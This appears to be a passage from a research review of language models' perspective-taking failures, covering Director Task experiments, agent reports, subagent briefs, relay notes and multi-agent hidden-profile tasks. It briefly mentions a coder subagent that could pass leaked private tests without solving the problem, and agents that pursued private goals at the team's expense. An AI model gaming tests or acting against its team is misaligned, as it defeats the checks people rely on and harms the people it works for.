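Jeon and Lee (2026), in *PICTURE*, argue instead for keeping the unseen events in the prompt and having the model spell out what the character does not know. They point out that models asked to filter a story sometimes remove the wrong events, as happened with Zhang's self-filter. Their method beat earlier prompting methods by an average of 7.3% on questions about false beliefs, but the newest model they tested was GPT-4o, and the questions had fixed answers. In Zhang's freer task, stating the character's ignorance helped only partly. A plain sentence saying that the character did not speak the language lowered net use by 33 points, but six of the 11 models stayed between 39 and 69.

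The character view is clearly the better option when the software has a correct record of who perceived what, as a game does. An agent with a long context window of tool outputs, old notes and emails often lacks such a record. Zhang's scenes are short and contain one hidden fact, so they don't show how well anyone could reconstruct it.

### The Director Task with pictures

In the Director Task, described earlier, a participant follows instructions from someone who cannot see every object. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, gave a version of it to nine models that can read images. (Their first author is not the Zhang of the role-play study.) Each picture shows coloured blocks on a table, with a partition hiding one block from a director on the far side. If the director asks for the largest block and that block is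 hidden, the right choice is the largest one the director can see.

The models correctly identified which blocks the director could see 71.3% of the time. When a separate prompt asked which block to move, they were correct 12.0% of the time and picked the hidden block 77.8% of the time. The 12.0% average is a little misleading, because Gemini 3.0 Pro got all twelve scenes right and the other eight models managed one correct answer between them. When a single prompt asked first what the director could see and then which block to move, accuracy on the move rose to 59.3%. Gemini 3.5 Flash went from zero to twelve correct out of twelve, but GPT-5.4 stayed at zero.

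In a control without the partition, all seven models tested chose correctly every time, so they could find the largest block and follow the instruction. People also make the error. Zhang and colleagues measure it by subtracting accuracy on the move from accuracy on what the director sees. This gap was 59 points for the models and about 44 for adults in published studies. These figures are rough because the main test used only twelve scenes and no step-by-step reasoning.

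Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in a larger survey, *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models*, which asked 103 models how a string of characters would look to someone viewing it from the opposite side. Most did worse than chance, and about three-quarters of the errors reproduced the camera's view. The task also requires rotating the characters, so a model could consider the other person's view and still fail.

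### An objection from the order of the questions

A model that correctly reports the director's view in the Director Task but then moves the hidden block is usually interpreted as having failed to use that perspective. Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) dispute this interpretation in *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose*, although three of them also worked on the earlier study. They argue that a test that asks for both the report and the move assumes that asking for the report doesn't change the move. They checked this assumption with 160 pictures and pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they asked what the director could see.

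It changed a lot. The table shows how often each model chose the hidden block when told "move the largest block" and asked which block it would move. In the last column, the prompt included the question and stated that the director doesn't know about the hidden block and refers only to visible ones.

| Model | Without the question | With the question | With the question and the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
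| GPT-5.5 | 2.0% | 13.8% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.0% | 13.8% | 1.4% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.5% | 52.5% | 0.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.6% | 91.9% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.8% | 82.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.3% | 78.3% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 24.9% | 41.8% | 2.5% |
| Muse Glimmer-30B | 20.8% | 20.4% | 18.1% |
| Grok 4.6 | 3.0% | 2.4% | not tested |

The question raised the six GPT models' error rates by 12 to 88 percentage points, though the models mostly reported correctly what the director could see. GPT-6 Astra, tested only with the question, chose the hidden block in 2 of 800 replies.

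Guo and colleagues think the question changes how a model understands the request. After a conversation has covered the director's view, "which number will you move?" can seem to ask about something else, namely the model's own view. People make the same kind of inference in surveys. If an interviewer introduces two questions together, one about respondents' relationships and one about their lives as a whole, respondents tend to leave the relationship out of the second answer.

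Several results support this account. Asking the GPT models about the number of blocks beforehand had little effect, so not just any preliminary question is enough. When the models were asked which block the director meant, asking about visibility first raised errors by at most 3.6 points. Changing "which number will you move?" to "which number does the director want you to move?" reduced errors in the six GPT models by 12 to 76 points.

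These GPT models do not reveal their reasoning, but Qwen3.8-27B does. With the visibility question, it chose a hidden block 334 times, and in 318 of those cases its reasoning treated the block as hidden from the director. It chose the block anyway, apparently because it interpreted the request as being about its own view. An evaluator who saw only the correct report and the wrong move would have recorded a failure of perspective-taking.

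The objection only partly applies to the earlier result. Zhang and colleagues asked about the move in a separate prompt, so the visibility question cannot have caused the 12.0%. The ambiguity of the request still could have, since nothing in it said which blocks the director's words covered. The measurement is also unstable. When the prompt did not ask about visibility, GPT-5.5 chose the hidden block in ten of twelve scenes in the August study and in 2% of replies in October. The labels, scenes and wording all differed, and in October the models reasoned before they answered. Asking about visibility improved results in August but worsened them in October, and Guo and colleagues cannot say why. Prunty, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models*, had already found that OpenAI models struggled with "leftmost" and "rightmost" specifically when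 the instruction used them from the director's point of view.

The role-play leaks are harder to explain this way. Zhang used a separate call to ask what the character could perceive, so the question could not have influenced the character's reply. Ambiguity is also a poor explanation, because in the Director Task one sentence about what the director knows and refers to nearly eliminated the error in most models, whereas the comparable rule in the role-play study removed only about a quarter of the leak. The open-weight models seem to have real difficulty withholding facts.

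### One model with everyone's information

In all of these experiments, a single model is given all the information, including what the other party lacks. Kim and colleagues call the model in their test an "omniscient observer". By contrast, the manufacturer's agent in the outage example sees only its own context window, and nothing there indicates that the supplier has not seen the error message.

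The role-play study is therefore strong evidence of the curse of knowledge but offers little evidence about the illusion of transparency. If anything, the results on the separate question about what the character could perceive suggest that the transparency gap is small when the scene makes clear who has access to what. The models stated a correct second-order belief but failed to use it. Agents that must pass information to teammates could fail in the same way.

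FANToM comes closer to measuring a mistaken belief because it includes direct questions about who knows a fact. When models had to list the characters who knew it, they more often included someone who had been out of the room than omitted someone who had been present, as the illusion of transparency would predict. But on yes-or-no questions about the same facts, the opposite error was more common. The models also date from 2023 or earlier.

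The two biases can also have opposite effects on an agent's messages. A model that leaks in Zhang's scenes tells a companion something it should have withheld, while an agent that wrongly thinks its counterpart already knows about an outage fails to mention it. A high net use score is therefore no reason to expect silence about an outage, and GPT-6 Sol's near-perfect score doesn't guarantee that it would explain one to a supplier.

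The best remedy, removing the information, does not work for an agent that has to decide what to communicate either. When a model plays the supplier in a rehearsal, software can improve the rehearsal by removing mentions of the outage from the model's context window. But the agent deciding whether to tell the supplier needs information about both the outage and the supplier's unawareness of it.

Zhang's twin scenes could be adapted to test the manufacturer's agent. In one version, the manufacturer's orders stop because of a two-day payment failure, and in the other, they stop because it has switched to a competitor. In both, the supplier's agent sees only that the orders have stopped. If the manufacturer's agent predicts that the supplier will act differently in the two versions, its private knowledge has influenced the prediction. To find out whether it also believes that the supplier knows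 why the orders stopped, the experimenter would have to measure the transparency gap in separate runs, because Guo and colleagues have shown that a question can affect the answer that follows.

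## Experiments on reports, briefs and handoffs

An agent that has done some work usually has to write about it for someone who has not seen it: the person who asked for it, a subagent that will do the next part, or a later session of the same agent. An agent that overestimates how much this reader knows will leave things out or use words the reader cannot understand.

The first evidence that models assume too much shared understanding came from ordinary conversation. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) took written conversations in which one person teaches, supports or tries to persuade another, and had GPT-3.5 write the teacher's, supporter's or persuader's next message from the same history. They counted three signs of grounding: asking what the other person meant, asking a follow-up question and acknowledging what the other person had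 said. GPT-3.5 was on average 77.5% less likely than the human to do any of these. When a student described being the leader of the class, "like the president or mayor", the human teacher asked, "Oh, like a head girl?" GPT-3.5 replied that this was great to hear and that leading a class was a big responsibility.

Shaikh and colleagues describe such replies as presuming common ground. That description fits the text, but a model may also fail to ask because it has learned to answer. In one training dataset that pairs better answers with worse ones, questions were rarer in the better answers (13.8%) than in the worse (18.4%). Training a small model on these data reduced its agreement with people about when to ask or acknowledge. Instructions did not fix the problem. Prompting GPT-3.5 to ask more raised its follow-up questions from 11% to 42% of messages in the emotional support conversations,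 compared with 28% for humans, and many came where the human had not asked one.

### Reports to the person who asked

Jiang and colleagues tested whether someone who delegates a job can understand the agent's reply. Eight models each worked on four projects, such as changing the price of a subscription product or getting a small model to answer questions about long documents. For each project, a script supplied 15 messages from the requester over three sessions, for a total of 480 replies. The requester had seen these messages, any attached files and the agent's earlier replies, but not the agent's tool calls, tool outputs, notes, summaries or saved memory. The agent's system prompt did not mention who would read the replies.

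Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, read each reply in the requester's place. It received what the requester had seen and listed the questions the requester would need answered to understand the reply, such as which paper a code refers to. For each question, it then had to quote a passage from the reply or the earlier material that answered it. A question without such a passage counted as an information gap. A reply failed if it had any gap, was in the wrong language or did not answer the request.

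This standard is strict, but people applied a similar one. Five annotators judged 300 replies from the requester's position, and the reader model agreed with their majority on 82%. The model's Cohen's kappa with the majority, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.60. Each annotator's kappa with the majority of the other four was between 0.57 and 0.68. The model failed 205 of the replies and the majority failed 191, so the model's failure rates may be a few points too high.

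Of the 480 replies, 54% failed. GPT-5.6 Sol failed least often (30%) and Claude Opus 5 most often (82%). Replies that followed three or more turns of tool use failed 70% of the time, compared with 40% after one or two turns and 48% after none. Claude Opus 5 typically used more tools before replying, but this doesn't fully explain the difference between the models. Among replies that followed three or more turns of tool use, Claude Opus 5 failed 89% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 54%.

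In one case, the requester asked Claude Opus 5 for a survey of ways to bring a small model close to large-model quality on long documents. After 41 tool calls, the agent reported that one method had done worse on legal texts, "exactly R07's stated failure mode", and that another result refined the finding of R09. R07 and R09 were codes that a literature index had used for two papers it returned to the agent. They meant nothing to the requester, who had never seen the index.

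Of the failed replies, 46% contained a pointer to material the reader had not seen, such as "R07". Some of the same replies were among the 42% that contained a coined label, a name the agent had introduced during its work, such as "crn_hierbm25_L". About 28% did not answer the request, and 24% left an established technical term unexplained. Coined labels can outlast the session in which they arose. 23% of them first appeared in project notes that the agent had written earlier and then reloaded. They are avoidable, however, as none of GPT-5.6 Sol's 18 failed replies contained one.

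### Telling the agent what its reader has seen

An agent might write "R07" because it thinks the requester knows the code, or because it knows the requester doesn't but fails to adjust its wording. To see what would reduce such failures, Jiang and colleagues returned to 256 points where an agent had been about to reply and generated new replies under several conditions. They also had a model check each reply for errors and omissions against the record of the work.

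| How the reply was produced | Failure rate | Errors and omissions per reply |
|---|---|---|
| By default | 0.52 | 1.41 |
| With a notice of what the user has seen | 0.50 | 1.34 |
| With the same information and a list of what the reply must contain | 0.43 | 1.07 |
| In a new conversation, from the work record | 0.47 | 1.37 |
| In a new conversation, from a list of results | 0.49 | 1.45 |
| In a new conversation, from the work record, with the list of required contents | 0.42 | 1.16 |
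| By a second model rewriting the default reply | 0.36 | 1.13 |

The notice told the agent that the user had seen only their own messages and the agent's replies, not its tool calls, outputs or notes. The failure rate fell only slightly, and the drop could easily be chance. The more successful instruction repeated the notice, then told the agent to answer the latest message first, say what it had done, give the result and the next step, say where to check the evidence, and define any name the user had not seen.

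The notice mostly did not lead agents to explain codes like R07, as it should have if they had used the codes because they thought the requester knew them. This suggests that the agents knew the requester did not know the codes, either before the notice or because of it, but failed to use that knowledge when they wrote. Zhang found the same pattern in role play, where models correctly stated what a character could not hear and then repeated it.

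The evidence for this reading is indirect. Nobody asked the agents what they thought the requester knew, so there is no value of p from which to calculate a transparency gap. The two instructions also differed in both content and position. The notice was in the system prompt, which can be tens of thousands of tokens before the reply in a long job, while the list of required contents came just before the reply. The notice might have worked better there. Results also varied by model. With the notice, Kimi K2.6's failure rate fell from 0.56 to 0.41 and Claude Opus 5's rose from 0.72 to 0.84, but each figure is based on only 32 replies.

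The new conversations are a partial test of another possible cause, which is that a context window has no labels showing who else has seen a passage. In them, the exchange with the user and the record of the agent's work had separate headings. The failure rate was 0.47, not significantly different from the default. Replacing the record with a list of results helped no more than the headings did, although removing private material had stopped the leaks in role play. The agent wrote the list itself, so the list could still have contained its working names.

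DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote the rewrites from the request, the agent's reply, the work record and the same list of required contents. Five people who did not know which version they were reading failed 52% of the original replies and 32% of the rewrites. Knowing less about the work doesn't explain the second model's better results, because it had the work record too. In one case it replaced the tool name "read_file" with "the file-viewing tool". Having a draft to correct and no other task may have helped, but the experiment doesn't separate this from the change of model.

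Repeated attempts also suggest that agents can write for an uninformed reader. The open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was tested at 100 reply points. By default, 36% of its replies were usable, but at 81% of the points at least one of 16 attempts was usable. With the list of required contents and a new conversation, these figures rose to 52% and 97%.

### Briefs for subagents

When a main agent delegates a job, it has to judge in advance what information each subagent needs. Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested 33 models on this in *PerspectiveGap*. Each of their 110 scenarios describes a team with two to six roles, such as a coder and a reviewer, and supplies 7 to 13 pieces of information in random order. The model assigns the pieces to roles in one version of the task and writes a prompt for each role in the other. The correct answer gives each role exactly the pieces it needs. One piece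 in every scenario is a distractor, such as advice on how to format prompts, which may help the model with its own task but is useless to the subagents.

An answer passes only if every role gets everything it needs and nothing else. On average, 17.2% of answers passed. GPT-5.5 passed 62.0% of the time, and no other model exceeded 43%. Claude Opus 4.8, despite its skill at coding, passed only 13.9% of the time.

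The models gave an average of 2.2 pieces of information per scenario to roles that did not need them, counting each role separately. The distractor accounted for only about a third of these. Some misplaced information could do harm. For example, a coder that receives the private tests meant for the reviewer can write code that passes them without solving the problem. The models also withheld background that several roles needed. Depending on how the team was organised, the roles that produced work lacked this background in 12% to 39% of cases, and reviewers lacked it in 17% to 45%.

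Overrating what subagents know would explain why a model omits information, but not why it also sends the coder the reviewer's instructions. The two errors together suggest that models have trouble working out what each job requires, which is the selection problem Chu and Shen describe. Sun and colleagues interpret the errors as a failure to take each subagent's perspective. That may well be right, but whether a reviewer needs some background is a separate question from whether the reviewer already has it.

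The missing background is still the best candidate for an illusion of transparency, because the main agent has it in its context window and could easily assume the whole team knows it. But an agent that made this mistake should omit the background for every role. In nine of the ten types of team, the main agent omitted it more often for reviewers than for producers, so the models seem to have been judging who needed it. The models were also instructed to include only the information each agent needed, which may have encouraged omissions.

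One unusual error fits the illusion of transparency better. Some models put the instruction to read a file inside that file. The main agent can see the instruction, but the subagent sees it only after opening the file. Sun and colleagues do not report how often this happens.

Knowing what a role needs is not always enough to write a prompt that passes. GPT-5.4 passed 25.5% of the time in the version of the task where it assigned information, but only 2.3% in the version where it wrote the prompts. GPT-5.5 did better when it wrote the prompts, passing 68.6% of the time compared with 55.5% when it assigned information. Asking models to first list what each subagent needed, and why, did not raise the pass rate for written prompts in any of the three small models tested.

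These pass rates depend on an answer key that the researchers wrote and checked themselves, and people could reasonably disagree about whether a reviewer needs a given piece of background. The researchers also did not run the subagents, so the results do not show how often a flawed brief would have ruined the work.

### A field name that never reached the coder

In *AppSci-Bench*, Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) traced one kind of omission through to the finished product. Models had to build AI agents for business tasks, such as checking contracts for policy violations. In the researchers' own setup, a main agent, called the orchestrator, interviewed a simulated client and delegated the coding to a subagent, which saw only what the orchestrator wrote to it. According to the orchestrator's system prompt, the contents of any attached document would arrive in a field called "file_data".

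In one build, Claude Opus 4.8 told the subagent that the document text was "whatever is in the input". The subagent wrote code that tried the names "content", "data" and "b64". The finished agent therefore never saw the contracts it was supposed to review.

Srivastava and colleagues checked 292 builds by seven models for failures of this kind and sorted them by cause. They counted a handoff loss when the orchestrator had the field name but never passed it on. This happened in 29 builds (about 10%), and the rate was 23% for tasks with attachments. None of the 25 failures caused by a wrong answer format was a handoff loss. In 19 of them, the orchestrator had never obtained the required format from the client, and in the other six it had passed the format on but the subagent made a mistake.

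The orchestrator seems more likely to have overlooked the field name than to have assumed that the subagent already knew it. Of the 29 losses, 24 came from the contract task, whose specification had no section on the format of its inputs, so the name was less prominent in the orchestrator's context window. For a task about customer calls, the specification itself said to decode "file_data", and only one of 42 builds lost the name. The orchestrator had no reason to think the subagent knew more about contracts than about calls. Stronger models lost the name less often. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 never lost it in 18 relevant builds each, while GPT-OSS-120B lost it in eight.

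Srivastava and colleagues plan to fix this by giving the subagent the specification as a file. The orchestrator would then no longer need to keep track of the detail or determine whether the subagent had it.

### Notes from one agent to the next

Most of what an agent learns on a job is harder to trace than a field name, which an orchestrator either has or does not. When a handoff note in a real project is poor, researchers often can't tell whether its writer failed to understand something or failed to mention it. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) addresses this problem with 56 small text games whose rules form a known list of facts.

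In one game, the player sees two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps show how to set the dials. One button starts a timed operation and the other completes it, but only if the dials are right and the player has made one further move first. The screen doesn't show these rules. Each attempt, or life, earns a score from 0 to 5. The rules fit in 300 characters, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reached the goal in 96% of lives when given such a statement and 0.6% without it. The layout changes from one life to the next, so a note has to convey the rules, not just a winning sequence of moves.

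In the memory condition, one agent plays eight lives and keeps its whole history. In the relay, eight agents play one life each, and each leaves its successor a note of at most 300 characters. All six models learned less in the relay, falling short by 19% to 48% of the memory agent's gain over an agent with no information. For four of the models, the eighth relay agent did about as well as the memory agent on its fourth life, and for the other two, about as well as on its third life or earlier.

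Liu added two more conditions to find out where the knowledge was lost. In one, each new agent received the full record of all earlier lives. In the other, it received a 300-character note as before, but the writer of the note had read the full record. The loss then splits into three parts:

M − R = (M − F) + (F − C) + (C − R)

M is the average score with memory, R the score in the ordinary relay, F the score when agents receive the full record, and C the score when only the writers of the notes do. For GPT-6.1 Sol, on the ten games where its loss was greatest, the figures were:

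4.24 − 1.65 = (4.24 − 4.29) + (4.29 − 3.47) + (3.47 − 1.65)

2.59 = −0.05 + 0.82 + 1.82

Switching to a new agent caused essentially none of the loss. Limiting the record to 300 characters accounted for 0.82 points. The largest part, 1.82 points or 70% of the loss, arose because each writer could draw on only the previous note and a single life. This part made up 82% of the loss for GPT-6 Astra but only 40% for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra.

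Comparing C and R separates writers' ignorance of the rules from their failure to state rules they knew. Writers in both conditions received the same request and had the same space, and their readers started with only the note, so the only difference was the writers' information. Access to the record helped a great deal, which it should not have done if the writers in the relay had known the rules and left them out because they thought their successors knew them too.

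The notes support this conclusion. Liu gave each note to a model that had seen nothing else and asked it a question about each rule, with "the note does not say" as one option. In the 12 games graded for both conditions, GPT-6.1 Sol's later notes correctly stated 24% of the facts in the ordinary relay and 47% when the writer had the record. The next writer kept a fact that was already in the note 89% of the time but added a missing one only 14% of the time. The relay lost almost nothing in the 13 games that the model could solve within two lives, so agents that had worked out the rules evidently passed them on.

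Some writers may still have failed to mention facts they knew. Those with the full record left out about half of the facts, and Liu did not quiz them, so it is unclear how many of the omitted facts they had worked out. The experiment was also a lenient test for the illusion of transparency. The request identified the reader as the next player, who would face the same world from a different starting position, so the writer had a clear reason to explain the rules.

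Instructions to the writer made little difference here. GPT-6.1 Sol's relay score in the ten hardest-hit games was 1.65 with the ordinary request, 1.98 when the writer had to revise the inherited note and 1.57 when it had to keep a list of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open. Better instructions did help in the study of replies, presumably because those agents already had the information their readers lacked, whereas a relay writer could not pass on a rule it had not discovered. Longer notes of 1,500 characters raised the score to 3.83, probably because they had room for observations that no agent could yet explain.

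Liu recommends keeping the full record and writing each new summary from it, not from the last summary. This advice also applies to an agent that repeatedly compacts its own context, because a later session that sees only the summary cannot recover details the summary left out.

### A game with shared stories

In all of these tasks, the reader lacks something the writer has. But in *Beneath the Surface*, Ahuja, Li and Lampinen (2026) studied a case in which two agents have the same private material without being told so. Their game follows the rules of the board game *Dixit*. One player, the storyteller, secretly chooses a picture card and gives a clue, and the others try to identify the card among several. The storyteller scores only if some but not all of the other players guess correctly, so a good clue is one that only some of them understand.

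In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 had the same short stories in their context windows, but Gemini 2.5 Flash did not. The researchers told the two models in one version of the prompt that they shared the stories, and in the other that the stories were niche and other players might not be familiar with them. They then counted the clues that referred to a story and checked the models' reasoning for signs that they knew another player had the same stories.

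| Model | Informed that the stories were shared? | Clues that used a story | Awareness of the shared stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 96.2% | 96.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 83.0% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 92.7% | 90.9% |
| GPT-5 | No | 20.3% | 10.2% |

The second row looks like an illusion of transparency but may be closer to the curse of knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept alluding to stories even though it had not been told that the other players had read them, and its reasoning rarely showed any sign that it thought another player knew them. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that the stories influenced its clues without the model realising why they might be useful. If Gemini thought it unlikely that anyone else knew the stories, its transparency gap with respect to GPT-5 was negative, because GPT-5 did know them.

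The awareness figures are uncertain because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, and for GPT-5 the researchers could see only a summary of the reasoning. They also asked the models to name any story they used in a clue, which may have drawn attention to the stories, but GPT-5 received the same request and used them far less. The allusions were not a mistake in this game, since Gemini scored slightly more points as storyteller when uninformed (6.0) than when informed (5.4).

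The models could remember the previous three rounds, so they could have worked out what they shared. A player who keeps understanding allusions that another misses has probably read the same stories. Ahuja and colleagues found little indication that either model drew this conclusion, even though the clues and correct guesses could have helped establish common ground.

The game's most consistent result points away from the illusion of transparency. In a tournament without stories, 52% to 76% of the clues from seven models were so obvious that every other player guessed the card, and only 1% to 8% were so obscure that nobody did. For a card showing a dragon with several heads, GPT-5 gave the clue "Too many heads of department". A storyteller that overestimated how well others could follow its clues should have produced many more obscure ones.

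Stronger models gave 30% to 50% fewer obvious clues when they knew that a partner shared their stories, but they often alluded to a story in words that anyone could match to the picture. They apparently underestimated how much an outsider could work out, which is the reverse of the illusion of transparency. The cards probably contributed to this result, because all the players could see them when they voted and a clue could therefore succeed without any private knowledge. In contrast, the requester could not interpret "R07" without an index in which to look it up, and had none.

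## Team tasks in which each agent holds part of the information

In a handoff, one agent usually knows more than the other, but when each member of a team holds part of the information, every agent has something to tell and something to find out. An agent that assumes its teammates have the same facts may not share what it knows or ask what they know.

### The hidden profile

Psychologists have studied this problem in human groups since 1985 with a task called the hidden profile. The facts given to every member favour a wrong option, but the facts given to only one member each, taken together, support the right one. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) adapted the task for language models.

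In one of their tasks, four agents choose where a village should evacuate. It can go to West City over a bridge, to East Town through a tunnel, or to North Hill by a driveway or walking trails. All four agents know that West City has well-supplied hotels and that East Town offers shelter and volunteers. They also know that the school on North Hill lacks privacy and that a mudslide has blocked the trails. Each agent then has one fact of its own:

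- The river is just below the level of the bridge.
- A dam upstream will release water in a minute.
- A supply truck was heading to the tunnel.
- A massive fire blocks the supply truck.

The first two facts together rule out the bridge and the last two rule out the tunnel, so the village should take the driveway to North Hill. An agent can conclude much less from any one fact alone. Hearing that the river is still below the bridge is even reassuring to an agent that doesn't know about the dam.

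Nobody tells the agents that their information differs. Each receives its facts in one shuffled list, and nothing in it distinguishes the private fact from the shared ones. The system prompt also includes an instruction to keep messages to one or two sentences.

Li and colleagues built HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 such tasks. They wrote three, adapted five from studies of people and had GPT-4.1 generate the rest. They kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 agents were right at least 80% of the time when given all the facts, and at most 20% of the time when given only their own facts, before any discussion. Across 15 models, agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time after group discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best in groups, at 67.1%. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning had the largest shortfall, scoring 75 percentage points lower in groups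 than when a single agent had all the facts.

People also find these tasks hard. On three of them, people in groups of four were right 38.5% of the time after a 15-minute chat, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts. On the same tasks, GPT-4.1 was right 23.3% of the time in groups and 73.3% of the time when it had all the facts.

Larger groups mostly did worse. GPT-4.1 scored 51.4% in groups of three, 32.1% in groups of four and 2.3% in groups of seven. The trend is rough, since groups of six did better than groups of five, and the larger groups had only five tasks for each size, which were different from the small groups' tasks. Scores could also fall with group size without any agent holding a mistaken belief. The generated tasks are meant to require every private fact. If each agent independently mentions its own fact with probability 0.8, the chance that all the facts come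 out is 0.8³ (51%) in a group of three and 0.8⁷ (21%) in a group of seven. A fact that everyone holds is almost certain to come up in either group, because any member can mention it.

### Does failing to ask show an assumption that everyone has the same facts?

An agent that assumes everyone has the same facts thinks its teammates already know its private fact, which is the illusion of transparency. It also thinks they have nothing to add, so it doesn't realize it is missing information. Failing to ask teammates what they know is direct evidence only of the second mistake, though an agent might also fail to ask because it has settled on an answer.

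Li and colleagues conclude that agents cannot recognise or act on hidden differences in information. Their best evidence comes from testing GPT-4.1 on variations of the three tasks.

| Condition | Correct after discussion |
|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 23.3% |
| Agents told that their information differs | 36.7% |
| Agents told to share all their information | 46.7% |
| One of the four agents told to dissent | 49.2% |
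| A further agent summarises the discussion each round | 10.0% |
| Every agent's facts disclosed in the first round | 96.7% |

The 96.7% result under full disclosure shows that agents could use the facts once they had them. The 36.7% result, from agents who were told that their information differed, is the most informative about the illusion of transparency, because this notice should remove the assumption that they all have the same information. The notice recovered 13 of the 73 points that separate ordinary discussion from full disclosure. If it worked as intended, the assumption accounts for less than a fifth of the loss, though this is only a rough estimate because there were three tasks.

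Agents that had received the notice still had to work out which of their facts were private. With only a sentence or two per message, they could easily choose the wrong facts to share. Early agreement was also part of the problem. Adding a single dissenter more than doubled the score, even though the dissenter's instructions didn't need to include any information about who knew what. The ICML version of *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* adds a test of a simple procedure in which each agent brings up new facts and challenges the group's leading guess. This procedure substantially narrowed the gap across several model families.

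In the transcript of a good discussion, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote, "Your point about the dam is new to me", which told the others that the fact had not been shared. In bad discussions, weaker models wrote things like "I agree—let's choose East Town" before the agents had shared their private facts.

Even if the agents assumed that everyone had the same facts, this would not necessarily be a bias. Nothing in their prompts suggested otherwise, and developers often give a whole team the same brief. An agent could reasonably put the probability that a teammate knows about the dam at 0.9. The transparency gap would then be 0.9, since no teammate knows at the start, but the agent's guess would be sensible given the poor evidence. To show a bias, an experimenter would have to give agents some evidence of what their teammates have seen and check whether the agents' estimates follow it. Li and colleagues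 did not ask for such estimates.

### More turns for the same number of words

In other tasks, the players have good reason to know that their information differs. In *MT-PINGEVAL*, Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models play games in which each player has its own picture, chessboard or table of people. In one game, a describer sees a photograph and a guesser has to find it among six. Each player can write 128 tokens in total, spread over a conversation of 2, 4, 8 or 16 turns. Extra turns should never hurt, because the players could split a two-turn conversation into shorter messages, and extra turns should help if the players ask good questions.

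Extra turns rarely helped. On questions about a pair of images, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score with reasoning fell from 61.5% with two turns to 58.8% with 16, although its score without reasoning rose from 53.2% to 59.3%. All the models got worse at picking out photographs and geometric shapes. Scores rose in a game where the players look for the one person who appears in both their tables. But with 16 turns, a program that proposed a random person each turn beat every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning.

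In the picture games, the main problem was that players stopped too soon. When Gemini 2.5 Pro had 16 turns to identify a photograph, it used fewer than four on average, despite instructions not to finish until it was sure. In one shape game between two copies of a small Qwen model, the describer wrote "Black and white geometric pattern with diagonal stripes", and the guesser immediately picked the wrong shape.

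That description may have seemed clear to a player looking at the shape, much as a tapped rhythm seems clear to the person tapping it. However, the describer could not see the other shapes that the guesser had to tell it apart from, and the guesser ended the game. The guesser was too confident in its own understanding, which is a failure of grounding but not a mistake about what its partner knew.

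People did better at a similar photograph game in an earlier study, succeeding 86% to 91% of the time. Together they used about 60 tokens per game, with a median of five tokens per turn. The comparison is imperfect. People had to pick from more photographs, but they spoke aloud, had no word limit and never had to consider that none of the photographs matched. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the models' messages contained more information per word than the people's. In the chess game, the models accepted a partner's correct guess far more often than a wrong one, so they were not simply giving in to each other.

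### A cabinet number that arrived too late

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares what agents say about their teammates' knowledge with how the agents act. Its 300 tasks take place in a simulated house, where agents cannot enter certain rooms, can send only a few messages and have private facts, such as where an object belongs.

The researchers write each goal with an operator K. If φ is the fact that the fridge is open, K_a(φ) means that agent a knows it, and K_a(K_b(φ)) means that a knows that b knows it. An agent counts as knowing a fact if it has observed the fact or received it in a message. At the end of a run, the researchers ask agents about each other's knowledge, for example what state a teammate thinks the fridge is in, and score these answers separately from the physical result.

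On the hard set of tasks, none of the seven models completed any task in all three attempts. Each model succeeded in between 3.3% and 8.3% of single attempts, but the models answered an average of 45.0% of the questions about knowledge correctly. Gemini Pro had the widest gap. It succeeded in 6.7% of single attempts and answered 63.3% of the questions correctly.

In one failed run, three agents had to move a picture frame to the correct kitchen cabinet. Agent A knew it was cabinet 43 but could not enter the kitchen. Agent B knew where the frame was but could not enter the room it was in, and agent C knew neither fact. For the first four turns, A searched for objects and sent no messages. On turn 5, B guessed the cabinet and told C to fetch the frame and put it on cabinet 40. C did so on turn 10, and on turn 13 B announced that everything was done. On turn 16, A asked C to move the frame to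 cabinet 43, but by then C had no messages left and the run was about to end.

Juneja and colleagues say that A failed to foresee that B would guess. A might have thought its teammates already knew the right cabinet, or it might have known they didn't and put its other jobs first. Its recorded actions fit both explanations, and questions asked at the end of a run cannot show what A believed on turn 4.

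Another run looks more like an illusion of transparency. An agent opened a fridge, and one of its teammates was supposed to learn that it was open. The agent later used a working channel to send all its teammates a list of objects it had found, but it did not mention the fridge. This omission alone could not have made the task fail, because success depends only on the physical state of the house.

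The researchers examined 40 failed runs and attributed 37 to problems in coordinating knowledge. Only some of these involved an agent failing to share what it knew. In seven, an agent held back a crucial fact until a teammate had acted on a wrong guess, and in eight, an agent completed an action without making sure the relevant teammate knew. In others, an agent asked a teammate to enter a room that the teammate was barred from, or pursued a private goal at the team's expense.

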